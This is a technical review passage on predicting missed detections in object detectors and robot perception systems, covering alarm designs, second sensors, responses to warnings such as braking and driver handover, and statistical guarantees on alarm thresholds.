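The usual causes of difficulty also leave many misses unexplained. In *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021) checked whether the objects missed by two detectors, SSD and RRC, were largely hidden, cut off by the edge of the image, at least 50 metres away, or no more than 25 pixels tall. For both detectors, more than 28% of the missed objects had none of these properties. The two detectors also tended to miss different objects in the same images.

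An alarm that reliably flags missed objects has to detect objects itself. On images where the base system reports nothing, a perfect alarm would go off exactly when an object is present, so it would be a perfect test for the presence of objects. If it also gave each object's class and position, adding its output to the base system's boxes would produce a detector that misses nothing. (The argument resembles the one about biometric matchers in the section on single images.)

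An alarm can be useful with much weaker evidence than a detection requires. A car might slow down for a region that has a 30% chance of containing a pedestrian, even though reporting every such region as a pedestrian would sharply reduce the detector's precision. But the alarm must use some information that the detector ignored or never had. Otherwise, it is equivalent to lowering the detector's confidence threshold.

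### Five ways to lose an object

The detector itself may contain such evidence, depending on where in the network it lost the object. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) traced where two detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, lose objects. Both start from anchor boxes, a dense grid of preset boxes in various sizes and shapes.

Faster R-CNN first uses a region proposal network, which adjusts the anchor boxes and scores how likely each is to contain any object. The 1,000 highest-scoring boxes become proposals. RetinaNet skips this step and treats every anchor box as a proposal, which gives 163,206 proposals for an image of 640 × 480 pixels. In both detectors, a regressor then adjusts each box to fit the object more tightly, and a classifier scores the box for each class and for "background". Finally, non-maximum suppression removes duplicates.

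A detector can miss an object at any of these steps. The table shows how often this happened at each step on COCO, where Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7%. A box "covers" an object if their intersection over union is at least 0.5.

| Mechanism | What went wrong | What remains of the object | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal process | No proposal covered the object | At most a response in the feature maps | 20.0% | 5.9% |
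| Regressor | A proposal covered the object, but the adjustment moved the box away | The original proposal | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Background classification | Every box that covered the object scored too low for all classes | A low-scoring box in the right place | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Interclass classification | A box that covered the object scored well only for a wrong class | Usually a reported box with the wrong label | 12.2% | 9.5% |
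| Classifier calibration | Non-maximum suppression discarded the correct box in favour of a badly placed one with a higher score | The discarded box, and usually a reported box nearby | 7.1% | 6.6% |

The last two mechanisms account for less than a fifth of the misses. They are often the least dangerous for a robot that only has to avoid obstacles, because the detector usually still reports something close to the right place. Objects that no proposal covered are the hardest to recover.

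Most misses come from background classification. Miller and colleagues suggest raising an alarm wherever the region proposal network gives a high score and the detector reports nothing. In support, they note that the network had proposed a region covering the object in every case of background classification, which follows from their definition. They count an object under this mechanism only if some box covered it, and every box in Faster R-CNN starts as a proposal.

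A place among the top 1,000 proposals is also weak evidence that a box contains a missed object. The COCO images contain about seven labelled objects each, so nearly all the proposals are duplicates or background. A box in the right place is even weaker evidence for RetinaNet, which has a box almost everywhere. An alarm would therefore need to learn from the scores or features which boxes contain missed objects.

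The mix of mechanisms also depends on the setting. On images from robots that searched tunnels and caves, background classification caused 83% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 95% of RetinaNet's. On images in which a person rotated household objects in front of a robot, interclass errors were the most common cause, accounting for roughly 56% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 64% of RetinaNet's. An engineer should therefore measure the mix on images from the intended setting before choosing what evidence an alarm will use.

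### Detectors without anchor boxes

Miller and colleagues leave detectors without anchor boxes to future work. FCOS, one such detector from the section on internal features, predicts a box from each point of its feature maps. It should therefore behave much like RetinaNet, with few proposal failures and many low-scoring boxes on missed objects.

DETR is a transformer that outputs a fixed number of boxes, 100 in its original version, and labels each with a class or "no object". It doesn't use non-maximum suppression, so it lacks the calibration mechanism in the form that Miller and colleagues describe. DETR may miss an object because no output covers it or because the output that covers it is labeled "no object". The second case resembles background classification, but it may leave less evidence of the object. Training adjusts an output's box only when it matches that output to a real object,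 so the position of a "no object" box may mean very little.

*LFA* could predict from DETR's features which frames contained missed objects. This suggests that the features retain some trace of those objects, although such a predictor may work partly by recognising crowded or otherwise difficult frames.

### An alarm for missed traffic signs

In *Did You Miss the Sign?*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019) built an alarm that checks specific parts of the image for such traces. They noticed that when a traffic-sign detector missed a sign, its feature maps usually still had a strong response at the sign's location. The maps also had strong responses elsewhere, which the paper calls imposters.

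Their alarm takes one feature map from the detector, keeps the strongest response at each point and applies a threshold, which leaves a set of "excited" regions. The alarm ignores regions where the detector has already reported a sign. For each remaining region, it records the maximum value of 4,640 feature channels, and a small network classifies the region as a missed sign or an imposter. In training, a region counted as a missed sign if its intersection over union with a real sign was at least 0.5.

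The team trained both the detector and the alarm on Belgian images. At 80% recall, the alarm's precision was 89.97% on Belgian test images and 90.8% on German ones. Precision fell to 89.1% on the Belgian images and 83.0% on the German ones with simulated rain, and to 76.5% and 79.3% with simulated fog.

These figures are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state what share of the test regions were missed signs. Suppose there were 100 missed signs. At 80% recall and 90% precision, the alarm caught 80 of them and raised about 9 false alarms. Those false alarms would be 9% of the imposters if the test contained 100 imposters, but only 0.9% if it contained 1,000. With the same recall, an alarm that flags 9% of imposters would have a precision of only 47% on a road with ten imposters for every missed sign.

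The detector missed about 25% of the 2,162 Belgian test signs, or around 540, but the number of imposters is unknown. The fog result may also look better than it should, because the detector missed about 60% of the signs in fog, and precision rises when misses become more common, even if the alarm is no better at recognising them.

The comparison with other methods has the same problem. At 80% recall, one baseline had a precision of 29% and another 49%, but both worked on the detector's low-scoring boxes instead of excited regions. If those boxes contained a smaller share of missed signs, the baselines had a harder task.

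The recall figure also covers only signs with an excited region. If 70% of the missed signs had one, 80% recall on those regions would mean the alarm caught 56% of all missed signs. The alarm cannot flag a sign that produced no strong response in the feature map, as is likely for some very small or dark signs.

Rahman and colleagues show that lowering the detector's threshold, though simpler, isn't enough. To bring the miss rate in rain or fog back to its clear-weather level, the detector would have had to report every candidate box it produced.

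The traces seem weaker for laser scans. When Yatbaz and colleagues set TRIM to catch only half of the scans with missed objects, it also flagged 24% of the scans without missed objects, and about 27% of its alarms were correct. TRIM worked best with features from the early and middle layers. Adding features from the last part of the network made it worse, possibly because the later layers have already discarded much of the evidence of objects that the detector won't report. TRIM also counts an object as missed if the nearest matching box is more than 3 metres away, so some of its "misses" are objects that were detected but badly placed.

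### Broken tracks and disagreeing cameras

A detector often misses an object in one image but finds it in another that looks almost the same. *Failing to Learn* uses these inconsistencies in two ways, both requiring only camera images.

The temporal method uses a tracker, a program that follows each detected object from frame to frame. If the tracker predicts a car at some position and the detector outputs no matching box there, the position becomes a candidate miss. The stereo method uses two cameras mounted side by side and calculates, from each object's distance, where a detection in the right image should appear in the left one. If the detector outputs no matching box there, that position is also a candidate miss.

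Many candidates are wrong, for example because the tracker has drifted or because only one of the cameras can see the car. A second model, a random forest, therefore learns to identify the real misses using 11 features, such as the candidate's size and position and how much other boxes overlap it. For the temporal method, it also uses the track's length.

The team trained the detectors, the tracker and the random forest entirely on images from a computer game. They tested them only on cars, in other images from the game and in real driving images from KITTI. The table gives the share of candidates that were real misses and the average precision of the random forest. An alarm that flags every candidate would have an average precision equal to that share.

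| Detector | Method | Game: real misses | Game: random forest | KITTI: real misses | KITTI: random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Temporal | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| SSD | Stereo | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | Temporal | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Faster R-CNN | Stereo | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| RRC | Temporal | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| RRC | Stereo | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

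The best result, 0.94, is less impressive than it seems, because 87% of the candidates in that test were already real misses. The random forest contributed more with the weaker detectors. Still, the table shows that when a good detector's outputs are inconsistent, it has usually missed an object.

None of these numbers measures the share of all missed cars that the method found, because the evaluation covers only the candidates. The change in the detector's F1 score gives some idea of it. When the team added the flagged boxes to the detections on KITTI, the F1 score rose by 4.2 percentage points for SSD, 0.9 for Faster R-CNN and 3.6 for RRC. RRC's score reached 87.5%, so many errors remained.

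The two methods found mostly different misses. For RRC on KITTI, the temporal method flagged 1,335 and the stereo method 1,509, with 493 in common. Ecologists use the overlap between two rounds of trapping to estimate the size of an animal population, and the same calculation can estimate the total number of misses. The temporal method flagged 33% of the misses that the stereo method flagged. If it also flagged 33% of all misses, there were about 4,100 in total, and the two methods together found 2,351 of them.

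Ramanagopal and colleagues don't make this estimate, and operators can't rely on it to measure recall. False alarms from the two methods rarely coincide, which makes the estimate too high. Neither method can find cars that the detector never finds, which makes it too low.

The second problem is the approach's main limitation, as the team acknowledges. If the detector never finds an object, the tracker has nothing to follow and neither camera provides a box to transfer. Suppose the detector finds a certain car in half of all views, and its results in the two cameras are independent. When the detector misses the car in the left image, it has a 50% chance of finding it in the right one. If it finds the car in only 2% of views, that chance is 2%. In practice, the two images are so similar that the detector will often fail on both. The method therefore works best on objects the detector nearly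 found.

The tracker also relies on earlier detections, so during a drive it cannot flag a missed object until the detector has found it at least once. The team gives the example of a car that pulls out of a driveway and goes undetected for ten frames, by which time a collision may already have happened. On recorded video, an engineer could also run the tracker backwards to find these early misses.

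Long gaps in detection are another problem. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a case in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. A monitor that relied on this tracker would have no candidate to flag during those last five frames, when a warning would be most urgent.

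The approach may be more useful for studying a fleet's recordings than for emergency braking. When the team mapped the flagged misses on drives through Oxford, several intersections had about twice as many per frame as similar-looking ones. An operator could use such counts to fill a performance record without a laser scanner, but the record would omit places where the detector fails to find an object at all.

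### Patches where obstacle detection fails

In *IVOA*, Rabiee and Biswas (2019) trained a predictor that needs no earlier detection and shows where in the image a failure is likely. Their base system uses two cameras to decide whether points on the ground in front of a small robot are free of obstacles, and doesn't recognise classes of object.

During training, the robot also carried a Kinect, a depth sensor that served as surrogate ground truth. For each point on the ground, the team compared the Kinect's result with the stereo system's and cut out the surrounding patch of the camera image. They labelled the patch a missed obstacle if the Kinect detected an obstacle and the stereo system did not. The other three combinations were false obstacles, correctly detected obstacles and correctly detected free ground. The robot's 1.4 kilometres of driving produced about 6 million labelled patches.

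A neural network then learned to assign new patches to these four groups using one camera and no Kinect. On test drives not used in training, its accuracy averaged over the four groups was about 90%. Discarding the 30% of patches it was least certain about raised accuracy above 96%. The two main sources of error identified were reflections and the dark edges at the bottom of walls.

When the network failed to predict that the stereo system would miss an obstacle, it usually still recognised that an obstacle was there. This fits the argument that an alarm for missed objects must be able to detect objects. The stereo system misses a blank wall because the wall has no texture to match between the two images, but the network can flag the wall because it has learned what such walls look like.

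The team also trained the predictor for a second stereo program. In one scene, both programs mistook a reflection on the floor for a hole, but only the first missed a blank wall. Each predictor correctly predicted its own program's mistakes. One scene is little evidence, but it illustrates why the predictor has to learn from the program it monitors.

The predictor cannot learn about obstacles that both the stereo system and the Kinect miss, because their patches are labeled "free ground". Glass is a likely example, since infrared depth sensors often have trouble with it. Sunlight also interferes with the Kinect, so the team could train outdoors only when there was little sun. Glare was one of the main causes of failure, so the training data may lack many of the worst cases.

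*Introspective perception for mobile robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) later extends the idea to any perception program. A robot labels its own errors by checking whether different sensors agree and whether its estimates stay consistent over time. It learns to predict the size of errors as well as their presence. This greatly reduces the need for human labels, but if all the sources are wrong in the same way, the robot learns to treat the wrong result as correct.

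### A detector trained on another detector's misses

Yang and colleagues took the most direct approach and trained a second detector to find only the objects that the first one misses. The second detector needs nothing from the first except its boxes, and it needs those only during training.

The base system was SSD, trained on the everyday photographs of PASCAL VOC and then used on the driving images of KITTI. It missed 13,265 cars in 5,184 images. From 70% of these images, the second detector learned to draw boxes around the missed cars and ignore those SSD had found. On the test images, it found 88.1% of the missed cars with a precision of 82.0%.

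This recall is more meaningful than the figures for traffic signs and broken tracks, because it covers every missed car in the test, not only the candidates. The precision is probably too high, though, because the dataset contained only images in which SSD had missed at least one car. The test therefore doesn't show how often the second detector would raise an alarm on images without misses. The team also split the images at random, and KITTI comes from video recordings, so some test images may closely resemble training images.

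The choice of base system also made the task easier. SSD had not been trained on KITTI and the second detector had, so the second detector may have succeeded mainly because it had learned what cars look like in KITTI images. Training SSD on the same labels could have improved it, and the same objection about data applies to ALERT.

Results on other datasets suggest that it learned something more general. Adding its boxes to SSD's raised the F1 score by 8.2 percentage points on nuScenes, a set of real driving images, and by 4.8 points on the images from the computer game. The team points out that these gains are larger than those in *Failing to Learn*, but the comparison shows little because the earlier gains were on KITTI, with detectors trained on driving scenes.

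A fairer baseline would be an ordinary car detector trained on the same images. An engineer could run it beside SSD and treat each car that only the ordinary detector reports as a possible miss. Yang and colleagues did not test this, so it is unclear how much their detector gains from specialising in SSD's misses.

A second detector that uses the same camera image cannot find a pedestrian hidden in darkness or glare, however it was trained. It will also have trouble with kinds of objects absent from its labelled data, which are often the ones the first detector misses.

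### Foundation models, cameras and lasers as second observers

Recent work tries to get around these limits by adding a second system with different training or a different sensor. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* uses DINO, an image network trained without human labels, to monitor YOLOv8 for missed people. Two small networks each produce a vector of 64 numbers, one from YOLOv8's internal features and the other from DINO's summary of the image. Training moves the two vectors together on images where YOLOv8 found everyone and apart on images where it missed someone. The system rejects an image if the angle between the two vectors is too large.

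On COCO, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people when the system accepted every image. With a threshold chosen to reject 5% of the images on which YOLOv8 found everyone, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images. Some of this large improvement may come from rejecting crowded images, where YOLOv8 misses more people. The researchers did not compare their method with a simple rule based on the number of boxes.

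It is also unclear how much DINO contributed. A predictor trained on DINO's summary alone reached only 69.1%. The methods that used only YOLOv8's features reached about 65%, but unlike the full system, they were trained only on images without misses. The paper doesn't test a predictor trained on YOLOv8's features alone using images with and without misses, which would show what DINO adds. DINO's summary describes the whole image in 768 numbers, so it may contain little information about a small person in the distance.

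Under distribution shift, the benefit was much smaller:

| Images | People found, all images | People found, accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 36.2% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 19.3% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 11.9% |

The paper concludes that recall is 85% on both familiar and novel images, but this is inconsistent with its own results. The researchers expected the two vectors to diverge whenever an image contained something unfamiliar to either network, so that the system would reject the image. But YOLOv8 still missed 88% of the people in the tattoo images that the system accepted. The warning also applies to the whole image, so it doesn't show where the missed person is.

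A different sensor may record an object that is invisible to the first one, so it can help where a different network can't. The survey by Rahman and colleagues describes an early example, in which a program checked a camera system's map of the road surface against road edges found by a laser scanner. The laser scanner in Milton Keynes was used in a similar way for pedestrians, but only to build performance records.

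*CARE* (2026) reverses the roles and uses a camera to help a laser scanner that can concentrate its measurements on chosen directions. Such a scanner normally directs more measurements at objects its tracker is already following, so a newly arrived object may get very few. CARE reserves some measurements for directions where the camera detects something the tracker isn't already following.

In a test drive, the camera's detections matched a tracked object in only 19 of 648 frames. This suggests that the camera often reported objects the tracker lacked, but the camera was only roughly calibrated, so some true matches may have been missed. In another session, the camera stopped working, and new objects then received as few as 1 to 5 measurements, compared with 117 to 123 in areas the scanner already covered. Some objects that entered from the side went undetected whatever rule the system used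 to aim the laser.

An operator can also use a vision-language model as a second observer by asking it to mark every pedestrian in an image and comparing its boxes with the detector's. Those boxes need checking too. According to *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026), when such a model has to find the object a phrase describes, most of its errors are boxes of the wrong size or on a different real object. In long lists of boxes, the later ones are more often hallucinated. A hallucinated pedestrian would cause a false alarm, and if the model boxed a pedestrian the detector had already found instead of the one it missed, the miss would go unflagged.

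The same paper reduces computation by running a second model only when a lightweight check flags the first model's box as suspicious, which takes about 1.4 model runs per item on average instead of two. This works less well for missed objects. If the check depends on the detector's boxes, it has nothing to examine in a street scene where the detector reported no objects, and the second model may never run.

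### Misses that two observers share

A second observer's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many of a detector's misses it will catch. Suppose the detector misses 100 of 1,000 pedestrians and the second observer misses 200. If their errors are independent, the second observer catches 80 of the detector's 100 misses. If both have trouble with small and distant people, it might catch only 40, even though its overall recall is still 80%.

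A second observer should therefore be judged by its recall on the objects that the detector missed. The methods in this section vary widely in how independent their evidence is of the detector. Two side-by-side cameras record nearly the same image, and the same detector processes both views. A second network may have learned from different data, but it receives the same pixels. A laser scanner differs most from a camera, though both have trouble with small and distant people.

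An engineer can measure this recall only with labels that come from neither observer. People who check only the frames where the two disagree will find many of the detector's misses, but none of the objects that both observers missed in frames where they agree. The engineer therefore also needs labels for a random sample of all frames, including those where neither observer reported anything.

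## Acting on a warning, and what can be guaranteed

After a predictor flags a frame, the system still has to respond, and the possible responses need very different amounts of notice.

| Response | Notice needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the frame | None | Correct boxes are lost too |
| Look again or run a larger model | One more detector run | The second run may miss the same object |
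| Slow down or stop | Braking time, about 3 seconds from 10 metres per second | False alarms cause needless braking |
| Hand over to a person | Roughly 5 to 15 seconds | The person may not be ready |

Discarding a frame makes sense when its boxes are probably wrong and another image will arrive soon. It is a poor response when the detector may have missed an object. If a detector found six cars and missed a cyclist, discarding the frame loses the car detections and still leaves the cyclist undetected.

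The system can take a second look with a larger model, as in Soviany and Ionescu's routing experiment, or from a better position, as when the drone in the forest moved sideways. Either takes time, and the vehicle keeps moving in the meantime.

Slowing down works even if nobody knows what the detector missed. At a deceleration of 3.5 metres per second squared, a car stops from 10 metres per second in 2.9 seconds and 14 metres, and from 20 metres per second in 5.7 seconds and 57 metres. Even if a warning comes too late for a full stop, braking can still reduce the speed of a collision and leave more time to check the scene again.

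### Where to look again

Running a detector on the whole image at high resolution takes a lot of computation, and when the detector misses an object, there is no box to show which region needs a closer look. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) chooses the region using the planner, the program that decides how the car should move.

Their method, DGSP, first runs a detector on a small copy of the camera image. It then inserts a hypothetical vehicle at each point of a grid on the road ahead and checks whether the planner would choose a different action. Where it would, the system reruns the detector at higher resolution on that part of the image, in case the first pass missed something there. It also rechecks the detected objects that justify the current action, because one of them may be false or badly placed. The new detections can change the action, so the system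 repeats the process until it has no new regions to check.

Their main planner calculates how hard the car must brake to stop before each object in its path, and responds to the most urgent one. It decelerates if the required deceleration is at least 1 metre per second squared, and brakes hard if it is at least 3.5. To stop within a distance d from speed v, a car must decelerate at v² / (2d). At 10 metres per second, the planner therefore decelerates for a stationary object within 50 metres and brakes hard for one within about 14. On a road that looks empty, the system has to check the first 50 metres of the car's path. Once it has found a stopped car 40 metres ahead, it only has to check the first 14 metres or so, because only an object that close would change the plan.

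Pham Cong and colleagues prove that the final action is the same one the planner would choose after high-resolution detection on the whole image, provided three conditions hold. The planner must be of a suitable type, such as one that responds only to the most urgent object. The detector must find the same objects in a cropped region as in the whole image, and the regions must include every object that could change the plan. The last two conditions hold only approximately for real images, and the system does not check them while driving.

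On three driving datasets, DGSP chose the same action as whole-image detection on 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, using 22% to 27% of the pixels. Most frames need no braking, so even the low-resolution detector alone matched whole-image detection on 79% to 93% of them. DGSP corrected 87% to 92% of the frames where the low-resolution detector did not match, which is more informative than the overall agreement.

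The results for missed objects are weaker. DGSP found 41%, 51% and 75% of the objects that required braking and that the low-resolution detector missed on the three datasets. For pedestrians and cyclists, it found 24% to 45%. The main limit was the high-resolution detector, because DGSP found 85% to 97% of the missed objects that this detector could find in the whole image.

With DGSP, 0.4% of 465 simulated drives ended in a preventable collision, compared with 1.1% with whole-image detection. These are about two and five drives, too few to show a difference. The evidence is stronger for unnecessary hard braking, which fell from 3.97 times per drive with whole-image detection to 3.07 with DGSP. Pham Cong and colleagues say their results describe braking decisions, not driving safety.

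DGSP could work alongside a failure predictor, but it does not replace one because it does not estimate how likely a miss is. An engineer could have the car slow down only when the predictor flags a likely miss in a region where a miss would change the plan. The monitor TRIM already does something similar with a fixed corridor ahead of the car.

### Handing over to a person

Gurău and colleagues, citing the driving-simulator study *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and Lai, 2014), report that a driver can take up to 15 seconds to resume control and up to 40 seconds to stabilise the vehicle. Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, written for a British driverless-car project, gives the longer figure as 35 to 40 seconds before drivers had stable lateral control at 70 miles per hour, during which a car travels more than a kilometre.

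*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a newer review, gives much shorter times, mainly because it defines takeover time as the interval between a request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one analysis it cites, study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. These figures are compatible with the older ones, because a driver who has just touched the brake may still need many seconds to steer steadily.

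An average is also a poor basis for a safety margin, because some drivers take far longer than most. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes simulations in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when nothing urgent was happening. Drivers tend to respond faster in urgent situations and to alerts with sound or vibration, according to the meta-analysis *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*.

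Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need to take over and then add a buffer. Across the experiments they compare, the recommended total is between 5 and 15 seconds, and the averages are about 2.7 seconds for the takeover and 6 for the buffer. If the request comes much earlier, drivers may take it for a false alarm.

Few failure predictors give this much notice. Kuhn and colleagues' takeover predictor could warn up to seven seconds ahead, but it raised many false alarms. An alarm that depends on the detector's output for the current frame usually comes too late for a handover. Performance records suit handovers better because they are available before the journey starts.

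Danger can continue even after a prompt takeover. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) analyzes 6,206 takeovers on real roads from systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. In 2,031 of them, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before.

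Some of that decline is unavoidable, since a car that is closing in will continue to close in until the brakes take effect. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the handover. Still, the finding is a good reason to keep collision avoidance active while the driver takes over. The study did not test whether a failure predictor would have made these handovers safer.

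### An alarm threshold with a guarantee

Whatever the response, someone has to decide how high an alarm score must be to trigger it. A method called split conformal prediction sets this threshold so that the chance of missing a new failure stays below a target. It works with any predictor, however inaccurate. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, gives a simple version, which an engineer can adapt to a failure predictor as follows:

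1. Collect n labelled failures that played no part in training the predictor.
2. Compute the predictor's alarm score for each one, where a higher score means that failure is more likely, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the share of failures that the alarm may miss, α, and calculate k = α(n + 1), rounded down.
4. Use the kth-lowest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm whenever a new score is at least that high.

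With 99 failures and a target of 5%, k is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. If a new failure comes from the same distribution as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The alarm misses it only if its score is below the threshold, which means it is in one of the bottom five places, so the chance of a miss is 5%.

This 5% is an average over the sets of 99 failures that the engineer might have collected. An unlucky set gives a threshold that is too high. If the failures are independent and no scores are tied, the alarm's true miss rate has about a 44% chance of being above 5% and about a 2.5% chance of being above 10%. To be 95% sure that the miss rate is no higher than 5%, the engineer would have to set the threshold at the second-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest, which means more false alarms.

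The procedure uses only failures, so it does not limit false alarms. TRIM flagged about three quarters of the good scans when set to catch 95% of the bad ones. A conformal threshold would give it a valid guarantee of missing at most 5% of bad scans, but it would still flag most of the good ones.

### A fire alarm that met its target only on average

Sandireddy tested the method on two small detectors that look for fire and smoke in camera images. The alarm score was the highest confidence score of any box in the image, and a miss was an image with fire or smoke that raised no alarm. Sandireddy randomly split 4,306 labelled images in half 200 times, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it.

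At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the YOLOv8n detector missed 17.3% of the fire and smoke images, and YOLOv5s missed 8.4%. For a target miss rate of 5%, the procedure chose typical thresholds of 0.277 for YOLOv8n and 0.420 for YOLOv5s. The average miss rates were then 4.8% and 4.9%, with false alarms on 2.3% and 1.4% of the images without fire or smoke.

The target applied to all fire and smoke images together, and the results differed by type:

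| Image contains | Detected by YOLOv8n | Detected by YOLOv5s |
|---|---|---|
| Fire and smoke | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Fire only | 95.4% | 98.1% |
| Smoke only | 91.8% | 91.4% |

The easier images made up for the smoke-only ones, which both detectors missed more than 8% of the time. Those misses matter because faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire. An engineer could set the threshold using just the smoke-only images. This lower threshold would also catch more of the other images, but it would raise more false alarms. A street detector could have the same problem if it met its overall target but missed too many failures involving children.

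Some of the missed images scored 0.00 because YOLOv8n produced no box for them, even though Sandireddy kept boxes with a confidence as low as 0.001. Only a threshold of zero would catch these images, and it would raise an alarm on every other image too. If 2% of fire images produce no box, this alarm cannot usefully meet a 1% target.

### Bounds for a particular predictor

*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) describes predictors that warn that a robot will fail at its task, for example that a drone will hit an obstacle. The researchers wanted a guarantee that holds with high probability for the training data at hand, not only on average over possible datasets.

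They use PAC-Bayes theory, which applies to a probability distribution over predictors instead of a single one. The engineer fixes a starting distribution, and training then adjusts it using N environments. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(KL + ln(2√N / δ)) / (2N)].

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training moved the distribution from its starting point. The bound is therefore weaker for a predictor that had to change a lot to fit the data. With 10,000 environments and δ = 0.01, the square-root term adds 2.2 percentage points if KL is 0 and 5.5 if KL is 50.

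The team tested predictors for a drone and for a robot arm that picked up mugs. An error is either a missed failure or a false alarm.

| Task | Robot fails without predictor | Bound on predictor's error | Error in simulation | Errors in real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Arm, most reliable controller | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
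| Arm, middle controller | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Arm, least reliable controller | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

The simulated error rates are all below the bounds and fairly close to them. In the real trials, the middle controller's 13.3% error rate is slightly above its bound, but one fewer error would have made it 10%. These trials are therefore too small to confirm or refute the bounds.

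The drone needed about half a second to stop, so its predictor had to give a warning ten images ahead. It predicted all 11 failures in the real trials, but with so few failures, the true miss rate could still be as high as 24%. The drone's depth images were also calculated from motion-capture measurements of the room, so the trials did not test the predictor on real camera images.

Farid and colleagues also explain why a bound on total error is not enough when failures are rare. In their simple example, 12.5% of runs fail and the available evidence is noisy. The predictor with the lowest total error never raises an alarm, so it is wrong on only 12.5% of runs but misses every failure. They therefore derive separate bounds for the share of failures missed and the share of successes flagged.

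### What breaks a guarantee

Both kinds of guarantee assume that future failures resemble the recorded ones. If an engineer sets the alarm threshold from daytime failures, and 20% of night-time failures score below it, the alarm will miss 20% of failures at night, whatever the target miss rate was.

*Towards a framework for evaluation of spatial uncertainty for risk-based robotic decision-making* (Ening, Mohammed and Utne, 2025) gives a small example of such a shift. The team trained a predictor, intended to support operators of underwater robots, on 1,000 simulated attempts to pick up and move a part. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 64% for always predicting success. The team then simulated six more attempts using position estimates from scans of real parts. The predictor predicted that four would succeed, but all six failed.

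Video breaks the assumption of independence because neighbouring frames often show the same missed object. Ninety-nine failed frames may therefore amount to one independent failure. Farid and colleagues avoid this problem by counting each complete run as one observation. For a street detector, an engineer could count each missed object once, using the highest alarm score recorded while the car still had time to respond.

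Any guarantee is hard to obtain when failures are rare. The conformal procedure needs at least 19 recorded failures for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target. With fewer, k is zero and every image raises an alarm. If a robot succeeds in 99.9% of its runs, collecting 99 failures takes about 99,000 runs. Farid and colleagues name such reliable robots as a limitation of their approach. Simulation can produce failures faster, but simulated failures may differ from real ones.

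If the labels come from a laser scanner, objects that both the laser and the camera miss are missing from the calibration set, so a 5% target applies only to misses that the laser can reveal.
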